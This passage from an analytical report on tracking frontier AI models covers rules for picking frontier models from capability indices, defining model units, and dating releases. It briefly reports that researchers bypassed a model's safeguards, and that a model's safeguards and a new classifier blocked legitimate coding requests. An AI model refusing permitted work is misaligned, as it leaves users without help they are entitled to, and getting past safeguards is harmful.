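| Qwen 3.8 Max | 2 August | 156.4 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August | 156.2 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 August | 157.1 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Total included | | | 2 | 4 | 7 | 7 |

The record rule drops ten of the twelve. It excludes both Claude Opus 5, which was 0.9 points short of the record, and Grok 4.6, which was 6.3 points short. Over longer periods, the effect can be quite misleading. Claude Opus 4.6 came within 0.1 points of the existing record in February 2026, on the same day that OpenAI broke it with GPT-5.3 Codex. But Anthropic set no record between June 2024 and June 2026 in the September data, so a reader of the record list might think the company had spent two years away from the frontier.

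The record rule also needs a convention for models released on the same day. GPT-5.5 scored 0.1 points higher than the best model released before 23 April, so the rule, read literally, would include it. Epoch AI counts only GPT-5.5 Pro, the better of the two models OpenAI released that day.

The top-5 and developer rules each keep seven models, but only three pass both. The developer rule excludes Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, two of the four best models in the group, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already released something slightly better. It includes four models from other companies that fail every other test. The developer rule suits a tracker meant to compare companies, but someone has to decide which developers are "leading". If only Anthropic, Google and OpenAI count as leading, the rule keeps four models instead of seven.

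Under a top-N rule, a company that releases many versions of its models can exclude other companies' models. On 23 April 2026, OpenAI's models held the top five places on ECI. A weaker model from another company might have been more informative than OpenAI's fifth-best, but it would not have made a top-five list.

A margin rule handles near-ties best, but its result depends on the size of the margin. At 3 points it still keeps four of the twelve models, and at 4 points it keeps seven. Converting points into time or task length can help in choosing the margin. Epoch AI estimates that the ECI frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024, so 2 points correspond to about 52 days. When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon, so a model 2 points behind the leader would have had a horizon about a quarter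 shorter.

These conversions assume that a point means the same thing everywhere on the scale. Epoch AI says this should hold in theory. *General capability* argues instead that modelling assumptions determine the intervals, as they do for IQ. The step from an IQ of 85 to 100 need not be the same as the step from 115 to 130. An analyst can avoid this dispute by using only the order of the scores. For example, Kimi K3 would have set the record if its developer, Moonshot, had released it just before GPT-5.4 Pro came out on 5 March. Moonshot released it 133 days after 5 March, so a tracker could call it a little over four months behind.

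A rule that includes every model whose 90% interval overlaps the leader's depends heavily on how Epoch AI calculates the intervals. In July 2026, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, was 8.6 points behind GPT-5.5 Pro, and their intervals still overlapped. By September, Epoch AI's intervals were much narrower, and GLM-5.2's no longer came close to overlapping the leader's.

### Different indices, different frontiers

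All of these rules depend on which benchmarks go into the score. On 1 September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, gave both GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 a 61 on its Intelligence Index. On ECI, Sol was 4.9 points ahead, or about four months of progress at the recent pace.

A week later, Artificial Analysis reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had tied Claude Fable 5.1 for first place at about 40% of the cost per task. Astra fails the record rule because it only equalled the best score, although most people would probably consider it a frontier model.

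Comparing scores from different versions of an index can also produce false results. Fable 5.1 scored 66 at its launch in September, and PYMNTS, a business news site, reported that Fable 5.2 topped the index in November with 65. Artificial Analysis had almost certainly changed the scale, because its *GPT-6 Astra* lists a score of 57 for Astra, which had tied with Fable 5.1. An analyst who compared the 66 and the 65 directly would conclude that Fable 5.2 had missed the record.

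The November releases show that whether a model set a record can depend on which release date is used. Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second at its release, so it did not set one. Gemini 4 Carbon is harder to classify because it could have set a record with its limited preview in October but was already behind when Google made it generally available. Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 one day earlier, and according to PYMNTS, that model overtook Carbon on the index.

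Even a numerical rule involves some judgement, because someone must decide which models to test. Epoch AI gives priority to models that are plausibly at the frontier, and METR also chooses which models it evaluates. Some scores come from developers, who may report only the favourable ones. Epoch AI limits this bias by running tests itself and collecting results from independent leaderboards, but it cannot fully correct for developers who train their models to do well on particular benchmarks.

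### A model that leads in one field

General indices can miss a model that excels at one thing. OpenAI offers GPT-6 Cyber only to approved security customers, and PYMNTS reports that in testing it found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. This is strong evidence of cybersecurity skill, but that skill would do little to raise the model's general ECI score because, as Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains, the general index includes almost no cybersecurity benchmarks.

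Epoch AI has a separate Cyber ECI, for which it adds 34 cybersecurity benchmarks. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview has a Cyber ECI but no general one, so a tracker that relied on the general index would have no score for it. An analyst could apply the record rule separately in each field and give such models labels like "frontier in cybersecurity".

This makes the list longer and the question more precise. A specialised model that sets a cybersecurity record should count towards a forecast of the next cybersecurity record, but probably not towards a forecast of the next general-purpose leader. Epoch AI scales the domain indices to rise at the same overall pace as the general one, so they cannot show whether cybersecurity skills are improving faster than other skills. A model closed to outside testers may also never get enough scores to appear on any index.

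### Epoch AI's notability criteria

Epoch AI's database of more than 3,500 models uses a broader test that combines numbers with judgement. To enter the database, a model must have reliable documentation, include a learning component and have actually been trained. *Inclusion* lists six criteria for counting a model as notable, and a model needs to meet only one. Epoch AI has changed some of the thresholds, although one page of its website still shows the older ones.

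| Criterion | Older version | Version of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | Over 1,000 | Over 5,000 |
| Training cost | Over $1 million | Over $1 million in 2023 dollars, or at least 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater |
| Use | Over one million monthly users | Over one million monthly users |
| State of the art | Improvement on a recognised benchmark | Best existing model for a task of genuine interest, usually shown on a recognised benchmark |
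| Historical significance | Yes | Yes |
| Staff discretion | Not listed | Yes, for models at least as notable as the others |

Epoch AI counts a benchmark as recognised if it has at least 100 citations, at least ten submissions from three or more research groups, or an associated paper in a reputable peer-reviewed venue with the benchmark as a key result. Epoch AI also accepts other convincing evidence. For example, it considers GraphCast, a weather prediction model, state of the art because of comparisons on a weather database that is not a standalone benchmark.

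The new cost threshold rises with the cost of the most expensive model, much like the top-10 rule for compute. The 1% condition sets the threshold once that model has cost more than $100 million. If it had cost $500 million, a new model would need to cost at least $5 million to qualify on cost. A flat threshold of $1 million would eventually admit many ordinary models.

The citation change, by contrast, can affect old models as well as new ones. A model whose paper has 3,000 citations qualified under the older threshold but must now meet another criterion. Kumar and Manning based their forecast on Epoch AI's notable models, so repeating their count with newer data could give different numbers for 2017 to 2023, even though the models released in those years are the same.

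Notability is also a poor substitute for a frontier rule, since a model can be notable without being one of the best. Epoch AI counts the Stochastic Neural Analog Reinforcement Calculator as notable because it was one of the first neural learning systems, and a model can also qualify by having a million users.

### What judgement adds

Only some of these criteria are useful for a new release. Papers take years to collect 5,000 citations, many developers publish neither costs nor user numbers, and historical significance is hard to recognise in the first week. The decision will usually depend on state-of-the-art performance or staff discretion.

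A tracker that uses discretion can include models that a ranking would miss. Epoch AI gives the example of a model that has the best performance for its cost on an important task, but not the highest score. GPT-6 Astra's tie at 40% of the cost per task seems to fit. GPT-6 Cyber could qualify as state of the art because Epoch AI accepts a demonstration of ability when no benchmark result exists.

The drawback is that two careful people can apply the same standard and produce different lists. Sexton's list of frontier models, for example, includes DeepSeek V4. In the September data, DeepSeek-V4-Pro was 12.5 points behind the leader at its release, or about eleven months of progress at the recent pace. It fails the record and top-5 rules and any reasonable margin rule. Including it may well make sense in a memo about regulation, where a leading Chinese developer matters whatever its exact rank,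 but it would inflate the count in a forecast of when the next record-setting model will appear.

Analysts who use judgement can make their lists much easier to check by recording which criterion each model met and marking the discretionary entries. A reader who disagrees with those entries can then remove them and see how much the count changes.

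## Deciding what counts as one model

A rule for choosing frontier models works only if the analyst can tell what counts as one model. On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize, a nonprofit that tests AI systems on puzzles, published twelve scores for it on the same benchmark, ranging from 17.5% to 99.9%. ARC Prize tested the same model each time but varied how much it reasoned and which harness it ran in. A tracker could record the results as one model, six or twelve.

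The largest unit an analyst might count is the base training run, plus everything the developer later post-trains from it. A model family is a group of models that the developer brands together, such as Gemini 4. Each product name within a family is a named version, and a dated checkpoint is one fixed set of parameters under that name. For example, TecAdmin gives an identifier for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that ends in the date 29 September 2025. The smallest unit is a model in one harness at one effort setting, which controls how much the model reasons before it answers. A benchmark score measures this smallest unit.

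The order is loose at the top, because a family can contain several training runs and one run can supply several families.

### Training runs and families

Counting training runs suits forecasts of compute, chips and electricity. Epoch AI uses this rule, so it counts DeepSeek-V3 and R1 as a single entry. It chose the rule to avoid counting potentially many post-trained variants that are hard to track, though it accepts that some of those variants matter in their own right.

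DeepSeek's R1 is a good example of a model that should be counted separately from its base model, V3. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, about four weeks after V3, having post-trained the base model to reason at length before answering. An analyst who merges the two in a capability trend can either assign R1's score to V3's earlier date or use V3's score and miss the improvement.

The rule is also hard to apply when developers keep their methods secret. In its list of models above 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI merges the variants of Llama 3.1-405B into one entry. It gives OpenAI's o1 and o3 a row each, even though it thinks OpenAI probably built them on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o. If that model was GPT-4o itself, a strict count of runs would have 31 entries instead of 33.

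Google discloses a little more. Many of its model cards, which are short technical descriptions, state what the model is "based on". Google DeepMind's card *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) lists Gemini 3.6 Flash, *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) lists Gemini 3.5 Flash, the *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) lists Gemini 3 Flash, and the *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* lists Gemini 3 Pro. The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) also lists Gemini 3 Pro. Google released these six models between 18 November 2025 and 13 August 2026, an average of 54 days apart. If "based on" means post-training, all six came from one run, and a list of runs would have a single entry for the nine months.

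Google probably uses "based on" to cover more than ordinary post-training. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) describes each later model in the open-weight Gemma 4 family as based on Gemma 4. But the family includes models with 12 billion and 26 billion parameters, and ordinary post-training doesn't change the number of parameters. The phrase may also cover a separate run in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's output. The Gemini cards therefore show which model each one was based on, but not how many runs there were.

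The same uncertainty affects the seven November releases. Xataka's *Google ha convertido Gemini en una tabla periódica* reports that Carbon came from Gemini 4 Argon, which Google released in October, and that Hydrogen and Neon derive from Carbon. Google may therefore have released three models in nine days without a new base run. Anthropic and OpenAI could also have post-trained older bases, so the seven releases could represent anywhere from zero to six new runs.

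Families are easier to count, and they suit forecasts of a developer's next generation, such as when Google will release Gemini 5. When measuring capability, the best member should represent the family. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna on the same day. Their average ECI score is 2.4 points below Sol's, or about two months of progress at the recent pace. OpenAI could have lowered the average further by adding another cheap model.

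The main weakness of counting a family as one model is that developers decide where the family ends. Google described Gemini 3.7 Flash as part of the Gemini 3 family nine months after the first Gemini 3 model. A single date for the whole family would hide most of that year's progress at Google.

### The European test for modified models

Whether a modified model counts as a new one determines who must comply with the EU's AI Act. Before the rules were settled, Epoch AI expected regulators to exempt fine-tunes unless they significantly changed the original model's level of risk. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 keep that idea but add a compute limit. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1-405B, the limit is about 1.3×10^25 FLOP. If the company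 cannot find out or estimate the original compute, the limit is a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, that threshold is 10^25 FLOP, so the limit is about 3.3×10^24 FLOP.

The one-third test applies only when a different company makes the modification. The guidelines treat a developer's later work on its own base model as part of the same model's lifecycle, however much compute it uses. The Commission, like Epoch AI, would therefore count DeepSeek-V3 and R1 as one model.

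A tracker could borrow the one-third test for variants by the same developer, but it would rarely have the figures, because developers seldom publish their post-training compute. It would also have to decide whether to add modifications together, since two rounds of further training that each use 20% of the original compute would exceed one-third only when combined. The larger problem is that compute is a poor measure of how much a model has changed. A short, well-designed round of post-training can improve a model more than a long one, so the test is better suited to assigning legal duties than to finding new capabilities.

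### Several names for one model

Most trackers count named versions because those are what developers announce. Named versions are the natural unit for forecasting product launches, but names are less stable than they look.

GPT-6 Astra has two names. According to Engadget's *How to use GPT-6 Astra when it rolls out to you*, the model appears as "GPT-6 Pro" in ordinary ChatGPT conversations and as Astra in ChatGPT Work and Codex, OpenAI's coding product. An analyst could easily mistake GPT-6 Pro for a stronger model than Astra, because GPT-5.5 Pro has its own ECI score, three points above GPT-5.5's. A tracker needs a column for alternative names to keep Astra from appearing twice.

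Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are also one model, but the separate names reflect a real difference, which according to TecAdmin is in their cybersecurity and biology safeguards. They should share one entry in a list of capabilities, but a forecast of misuse should treat them separately because far more people can use Fable than Mythos.

Safeguards can also affect test scores if a model declines some of the tasks. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 blocks about 55% fewer legitimate requests than Fable 5.1 did. If Fable 5.2 scored higher on a cybersecurity test, part of the gain could come from fewer refusals. Mint's *Google launches Gemini 4 Neon with Carbon-level performance at 3x speed* reports that cybersecurity defenders will get a specialised version, "Gemini 4 Neon for Cyber". A capability list can keep one entry for Neon if Google only loosens the safeguards for this version, but if Google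 trains it further on security work, it is a post-trained variant and probably deserves its own entry.

A tracker that filters models by name can break when a developer changes its naming scheme. With Gemini 4, Google replaced labels such as "Pro" and "Flash" with the names of chemical elements. GoogleWatchBlog's *Gemini* (2026) identifies Hydrogen as the direct successor to Gemini 3.8 Flash and Carbon as the flagship. A script that tracked Google's best models by searching for "Pro" would have missed Carbon. One that excluded cheap models by searching for "Flash" would have included Hydrogen, which Google reported scored 57% on Terminal-Bench 4.1, compared with 18.2% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

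The number of names also depends on which list the analyst copies. Google announced general availability for six models in its developer release notes for September 2026. One, Gemini 3.8 Flash, was a general-purpose text model, and the other five produced speech or music. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* puts four of the speech models on a single card. A tracker of general-purpose models should exclude all five speech and music models by rule rather than rely on how a source groups them.

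### Several models under one name

Developers can also change the model behind a name. On 9 March 2026, Google shut down Gemini 3 Pro Preview and pointed its identifier to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. It did the same to Gemini 3.7 Flash on 8 October, 56 days after release, and requests for that model now go to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Someone who repeated an old test after that date could think Google had improved 3.7 Flash.

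Some model names are meant to refer to different models over time. Google's identifier for its latest Flash model pointed to Gemini 3 Flash from 21 January and to Gemini 3.5 Flash from 19 May. Tests of that identifier in April and June would have measured different models.

Where developers offer dated checkpoints, these are the right unit for repeating an old test or comparing results collected months apart. They are too fine a unit for counting releases, because a developer can issue several under one name with only small changes between them. When no dated identifier exists, the tracker should at least record the date of the test.

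### Tested versions and released versions

A score may also belong to a model that the public never received. In December 2024, OpenAI showed a preview of o3 that scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, an older benchmark of visual puzzles, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much compute. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium. OpenAI confirmed that the two were different models. It had also trained the preview, but not the released model, on some of the benchmark's public puzzles. A tracker that attached the 87.5% to the April release would have listed it at least 34 points above its published scores.

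Meta's Llama 4 caused similar confusion that month. Meta advertised a second-place ranking on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The ranking belonged to an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had tuned for conversation. The downloadable version later ranked about thirty places lower.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the Arena before the launch of Llama 4. Publishing only the best result from such a group inflates the score even if nobody tunes a model for the test. If all 27 variants were equally good and their measured ratings had independent, roughly normal errors, the highest rating would be, on average, about two standard errors above the true level. Real variants differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is usually genuine. The Arena's operators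 disputed parts of the paper, but this selection effect applies to any leaderboard that lets developers choose which result to publish.

Testing models before release is normal and often useful. ARC Prize tests some unreleased models and publishes the results no later than 30 days after public release. The safest approach is to give the tested version its own entry and merge it with the released version only when the developer or the tester confirms they are the same.

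### Effort settings and harnesses

The twelve Astra scores come from ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple games without instructions. A player must work out the rules and goal by acting, and the score reflects how few actions the player needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for six effort settings in two harnesses, and the cost of each run.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard (%) | Score, Provider Adapter (%) | Gap (points) | Cost, Standard (thousands of dollars) | Cost, Provider Adapter (thousands of dollars) |
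|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 | 35.9 | 26.1 | 17.3 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 | 39.1 | 37.3 | 18.1 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | 45.1 | 40.7 | 18.8 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 59.8 | 48.1 | 19.3 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 80.5 | 38.2 | 21.3 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | 61.5 | 49.8 | 23.5 |

The two headline results, 62.7% and 99.9%, differ in both effort and harness. The gap between the harnesses is 35.9 points at maximum effort and 80.5 points at low effort. Across effort levels, scores vary by 45 points in the Standard harness but only 3 in the Provider Adapter harness. ARC Prize uses a single run for each score, so the small differences in the right-hand column may be due to chance.

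Maximum effort was the cheapest setting in both harnesses, although more effort usually costs more. Oddly, Astra also scored higher with no reasoning than with low effort in the Standard harness. Analysts therefore can't estimate the score or cost of a missing setting by assuming that both rise steadily with effort.

Listing each effort setting separately suits forecasts of what a given level of ability will cost. For most other purposes, the settings should be grouped under one model, as on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, where a line connects each model's results. The tracker then needs a rule for which score to use. The highest published score gives the best estimate of what a model can do, while the default setting is closer to what most customers experience. Neon's score of 61 on the Artificial Analysis index, for example, comes from its highest setting. Later models may also lack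 a setting that earlier ones had. The two GPT-6.2 models have no "none" option, so a trend in scores without reasoning would end with earlier models.

### Why the harness changed the result

OpenAI had already found part of the explanation with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examines why Sol did so badly in the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move, so Sol had to work out the game again from only its past moves and some brief notes. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters.

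OpenAI changed both features by keeping the reasoning between moves and replacing deletion with compaction, in which the system summarises a long conversation and continues from the summary. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI ran this test itself and had an interest in a higher score. But ARC Prize later built the same two features into its Provider Adapter harness and measured a larger gain for Astra, which makes the explanation much more convincing.

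The two organisations disagree about which harness evaluators should use. ARC Prize wants the same minimal interface for every developer, and thinks a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. OpenAI recommends the settings it uses in its own products, because a test without them measures a system that few customers use. ARC Prize now publishes both results with separate labels.

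The Standard harness is the better choice for tracking a trend in model capability because it stays the same from one model to the next. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many articles, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's figure came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. This mixed comparison gives a gain of 92.1 points over the 56 days between the two releases, but the like-for-like gain was 54.9. The Standard harness also leaves room for later models to improve, whereas Astra has almost reached the maximum in the Provider Adapter.

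For a forecast of what customers will be able to do, the developer's own harness is more realistic. It also captures improvements in the surrounding software, which such a forecast should include. This argument is weaker for a harness built for one particular task, because a high score then mostly reflects its designers' understanding of that task. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-made harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

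### Choosing a unit

Small units are easier to merge later than large ones are to split. A tracker can therefore store each score with its checkpoint, effort setting and harness, and add columns for the named version, family and suspected base run. The same data will then support any of the counts below.

| What the forecast is about | Count one entry for each | What to merge or keep apart |
|---|---|---|
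| Compute, chips or electricity | Base training run | Merge post-trained variants, and mark runs that are only suspected |
| A developer's next generation | Model family | Merge all members, and use the best one's score |
| The next product launch | Named version | Merge alternative names, such as GPT-6 Pro and Astra |
| Growth in model capability | Distinct model, at its best effort setting | Merge versions that differ only in safeguards, and use one harness throughout |
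| Risk of misuse | Distinct model and set of safeguards | Keep Fable and Mythos apart |
| Changes between repeated tests | Dated checkpoint | Keep tested and released versions apart unless someone confirms that they match |
| The cost of a given ability | Effort setting | Keep settings apart, with the price on the day of the test |
| What customers can do with a product | Model plus harness | Keep harnesses apart, and mark those built for one task |

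## Deciding when a model has been released

The same model can have several defensible release dates. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, dated 3 September, describes the model as released that day and as the most capable one OpenAI had "broadly deployed". But that day OpenAI gave access only to a limited set of organisations, and its launch post promised the model to paying ChatGPT users and developers "over the coming days". ARC Prize had already tested the model, while Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, was still waiting to try it.

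### The dates a model can have

The table lists the dates a full record could include, roughly in order. An API (application programming interface) lets developers connect their own software to a model.

| Date | What happens | What outsiders usually know |
|---|---|---|
| End of training | The developer stops changing the model's parameters | Very little, though the knowledge cutoff gives a loose earliest date |
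| First internal use | Staff start using the model in their work | At best a rough period |
| First outside use | Testers or early customers get access | Often only that it came before the announcement |
| Leak or announcement | The public learns that the model exists | The exact day |
| Limited preview | Organisations chosen by the developer get access | The exact day, but not always which organisations |
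| Paid access | Subscribers on some or all plans can use the model | The day the rollout starts, but not always the day it ends |
| API access | Any developer who signs up can use the model | Usually the exact day |
| General availability | Any member of the public or any customer who signs up can use the model | The exact day, if access opens all at once |
| Withdrawal | The developer suspends or retires the model | Usually the exact day |

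The end of training can be hard to date because a developer may keep post-training a model until shortly before launch. First internal use is easier to date, at least for the developer. OpenAI's system card for Astra describes an alignment evaluation that can block internal use, so the company presumably knows the day it let staff start. In a post the week after the launch, however, OpenAI said only that this was "weeks before launch".

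Outsiders usually use a model before its developer announces it. Before Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, its own teams, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours trying to get past the model's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic's launch post also cites results from Stripe, a payments company that had already tried the model on 50 million lines of its own code. An analyst who dates first outside use from the first announced preview will therefore often be a few weeks late.

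A developer's use of the word "release" doesn't settle the date, because the developer can describe the same event both ways. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) described Claude Mythos Preview as "unreleased", although more than 50 organisations were getting access. Two months later, Anthropic described the same event as "releasing the first Mythos-class model" to a limited group. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, agreed with the April description, writing that Anthropic "didn't release" the model.

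### The staged release of GPT-2

Staged releases go back at least to 2019, when OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 one size at a time because it was worried about misuse. The smallest of the four versions, with about 124 million parameters, came out in February, and the largest, with 1.5 billion, in November. OpenAI had reported the largest version's test results in February, so dating those scores by the announcement would place them almost nine months before the public could download that version.

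Each release stage in 2019 gave everybody a larger model, so a tracker can give each size its own entry and date. In 2026, developers more often release a single model to a widening group of people, so the tracker has one entry with several dates.

### Three releases in 2026

The next table dates three releases from 2026. A dagger marks a date that doesn't come from the developer's own pages.

| Event | Claude Mythos Preview, then Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
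|---|---|---|---|
| End of training | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| First internal use | Some weeks before 7 April | Unknown | Some weeks before 3 September |
| First outside use | Several weeks before 7 April | By 26 June | By 3 September |
| Leak or announcement | Leak on 26 March†, announcement on 7 April | 26 June | 1 August† |
| Limited preview | 7 April | 26 June | 3 September |
| General availability | 9 June | 9 July† | 4 September† on the more expensive plans, Plus within days, API by 13 September |
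| Suspension | 12 June to 1 July | None known | None known |

The 9 July date comes from Epoch AI's data, and the 4 September date comes from *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra* (Hall, 2026), an article on the technology site 9to5Mac. The dates of the Mythos leak and of Astra's first disclosure come from secondary accounts and are the least certain in the table. Anthropic's posts about Mythos don't mention the leak. This is a common problem, since developers have little reason to document leaks.

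#### Claude Mythos and Fable 5

Mythos Preview had most of the features of a commercial product. Participants could use it through Anthropic's API and three large cloud platforms, and once their free credits ran out, they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. But Anthropic chose the customers and did not plan to make the model generally available.

Anthropic kept to that plan by releasing a different model, Fable 5, to the public. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic launched the same day as an upgrade to Mythos Preview. The 63 days between 7 April and 9 June therefore measure how long the public waited for that class of ability, not how long one model spent in preview. A strict tracker needs one entry for Mythos Preview, with the general availability column left empty, and another for the model behind Fable 5 and Mythos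 5.

Fable 5's public launch was unusually complete because Anthropic opened the API to every customer at once and AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, announced general availability on the same day. But Anthropic planned to include Fable 5 in its Pro, Max and Team subscriptions only until 22 June, and then to charge subscribers extra for it until the company had enough computing capacity. A tracker of what subscriptions include would therefore have needed an end date as well as a start date.

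#### GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI moved much faster with GPT-5.6 Sol, going from preview to general availability in 13 days. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company began with a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request and gave the government their names. Sobhan also reported the request in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026). The Stack, a technology news site, cited a Bloomberg report that 20 partners had access through AWS.

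OpenAI released only some of Sol's test results with the preview and held back a fuller set until the model was broadly available. A snapshot that included Sol from 26 June would have had to rely on OpenAI's first selection of scores.

Sol's general availability was also limited to paying users. Digital Trends reported in September that free ChatGPT users had never received Sol. They got GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest model in the family, about a month after Sol's launch. An analyst who counts a model as released only once it is available for free would have no release date for Sol.

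#### GPT-6 Astra

People knew about Astra for weeks before they could use it. OpenAI wrote in an early post that it wanted to deploy models like Astra "responsibly and broadly". By 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had listed Astra among the company's upcoming models. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) placed it at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which no earlier OpenAI model had reached. None of these posts gave anyone outside the company access to the model.

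The first customers got access two days later. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) identifies them as organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak Access programme. The next day OpenAI began giving Astra to Business customers and to subscribers on its $100 and $200 Pro plans. Plus subscribers, who pay $20, got access within days, but only in ChatGPT Work and Codex. Engadget reported that OpenAI excluded free users and subscribers to the low-cost Go plan at launch.

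Whether Astra was generally available on 4 September is a judgement call. Anyone willing to pay $100 could sign up from that day, which meets a literal definition, but the rollout was gradual, so someone who paid then might still have had to wait. Astra was not yet available through the API on 3 September, but OpenAI's post from the following week describes it as already available there, so API access began no later than 13 September.

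#### What the choice does to the gaps

The waits between preview and general availability were 63 days, 13 days and 1 day. Because they vary so much, the choice of date changes the gaps between releases, and can even determine whether releases appear to be speeding up or slowing down. If the waits had all been about the same length, an analyst could convert preview dates to general availability dates by adding a constant, and the gaps would stay about the same.

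| Gap between releases | By limited preview | By general availability |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos class to GPT-5.6 Sol | 80 days | 30 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | 69 days | 57 days |

The second gap is slightly shorter than the first when measured by preview date, but almost twice as long when measured by general availability. Two gaps are far too few to establish a trend in either direction, and the developers released other models in between, but the choice of date affects longer lists in the same way. Mixing the two types of date is also risky. Measuring from Mythos Preview's limited release to Sol's public release would give 93 days, which is longer than the gap when either type is used consistently.

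### Suspended and cancelled releases

Fable 5 was on the market for three days before Anthropic withdrew it. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those on its own staff. The company could not check users' nationalities quickly and reliably, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The government acted after learning of a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the method exposed no capabilities that weaker models lacked. The government approved Mythos 5's return to some American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July and was due to return to the cloud platforms later.

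Fable 5's release date should stay at 9 June, because Anthropic had opened the model to the public and its statement described the suspension as recalling a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Moving the date to 1 July would also cut the gap between Fable 5 and Sol from 30 days to 8. But readers of a tracker with only a start date would wrongly conclude that people could use Fable 5 throughout June. The model was unavailable for 19 of the 52 days between its launch and the end of July. A study of its early economic effects that counted all 52 days would overstate its time on the market by more than half.

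Anyone compiling a snapshot has to decide whether "the best AI" on a given day means the best model released to the public so far, the best the public could use that day, or the best anyone outside the developer could use. On 30 June, for example, the public could use neither Fable 5 nor Sol. According to Epoch AI's September estimates, Fable 5 was the best model released to the public by that day, but GPT-5.5 Pro was the best the public could still use. A snapshot that included models with limited access would add Sol and Mythos 5.

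Fable 5 returned in July with a new classifier, a separate AI system that screens requests, which Anthropic had trained to block the reported method. The company acknowledged that the classifier would also flag more harmless coding and debugging requests. Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, answers the requests that Fable 5's classifiers block, so it may have produced more of the answers in a coding test repeated in July than it did in June. The underlying model needs no new release date, but a careful tracker would record the date of the new safeguards next to the model's test scores.

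GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI held back in September, is the opposite case because it had a planned release date but no release. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had planned a public launch for October. OpenAI instead released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 75 days after the first customers received GPT-6 Astra.

Giving GPT-6.1 the November date would be a mistake, because OpenAI may have made GPT-6.2 from an earlier checkpoint rather than by training GPT-6.1 further. The safer entry for GPT-6.1 has an empty release column, a planned date of October and a cancellation in late September.

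Deleting the entry would be worse, because cancelled launches help forecasters judge how much to trust an announced date. An analyst who keeps only the launches that went ahead will wrongly conclude that developers almost always deliver what they plan.

### How laws define the event

Laws need to define release because duties start on the release date. The EU's AI Act uses "placing on the market", which means the first time a provider makes a model available on the EU market. Making a model available means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free.

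This definition doesn't require general availability, so a limited preview for a few companies could qualify if the developer supplied the model commercially in the EU. A preview confined to American customers would presumably not count, however many there were. The word "first" means that bringing back a suspended model should not create a second date. Under this reading, Fable 5's date in the EU would be 9 June at the latest, and its return on 1 July would not change that date.

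California's SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a frontier model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. The law excludes access given primarily for developing or evaluating the model. A developer must publish a transparency report on a new frontier model before or when deploying it.

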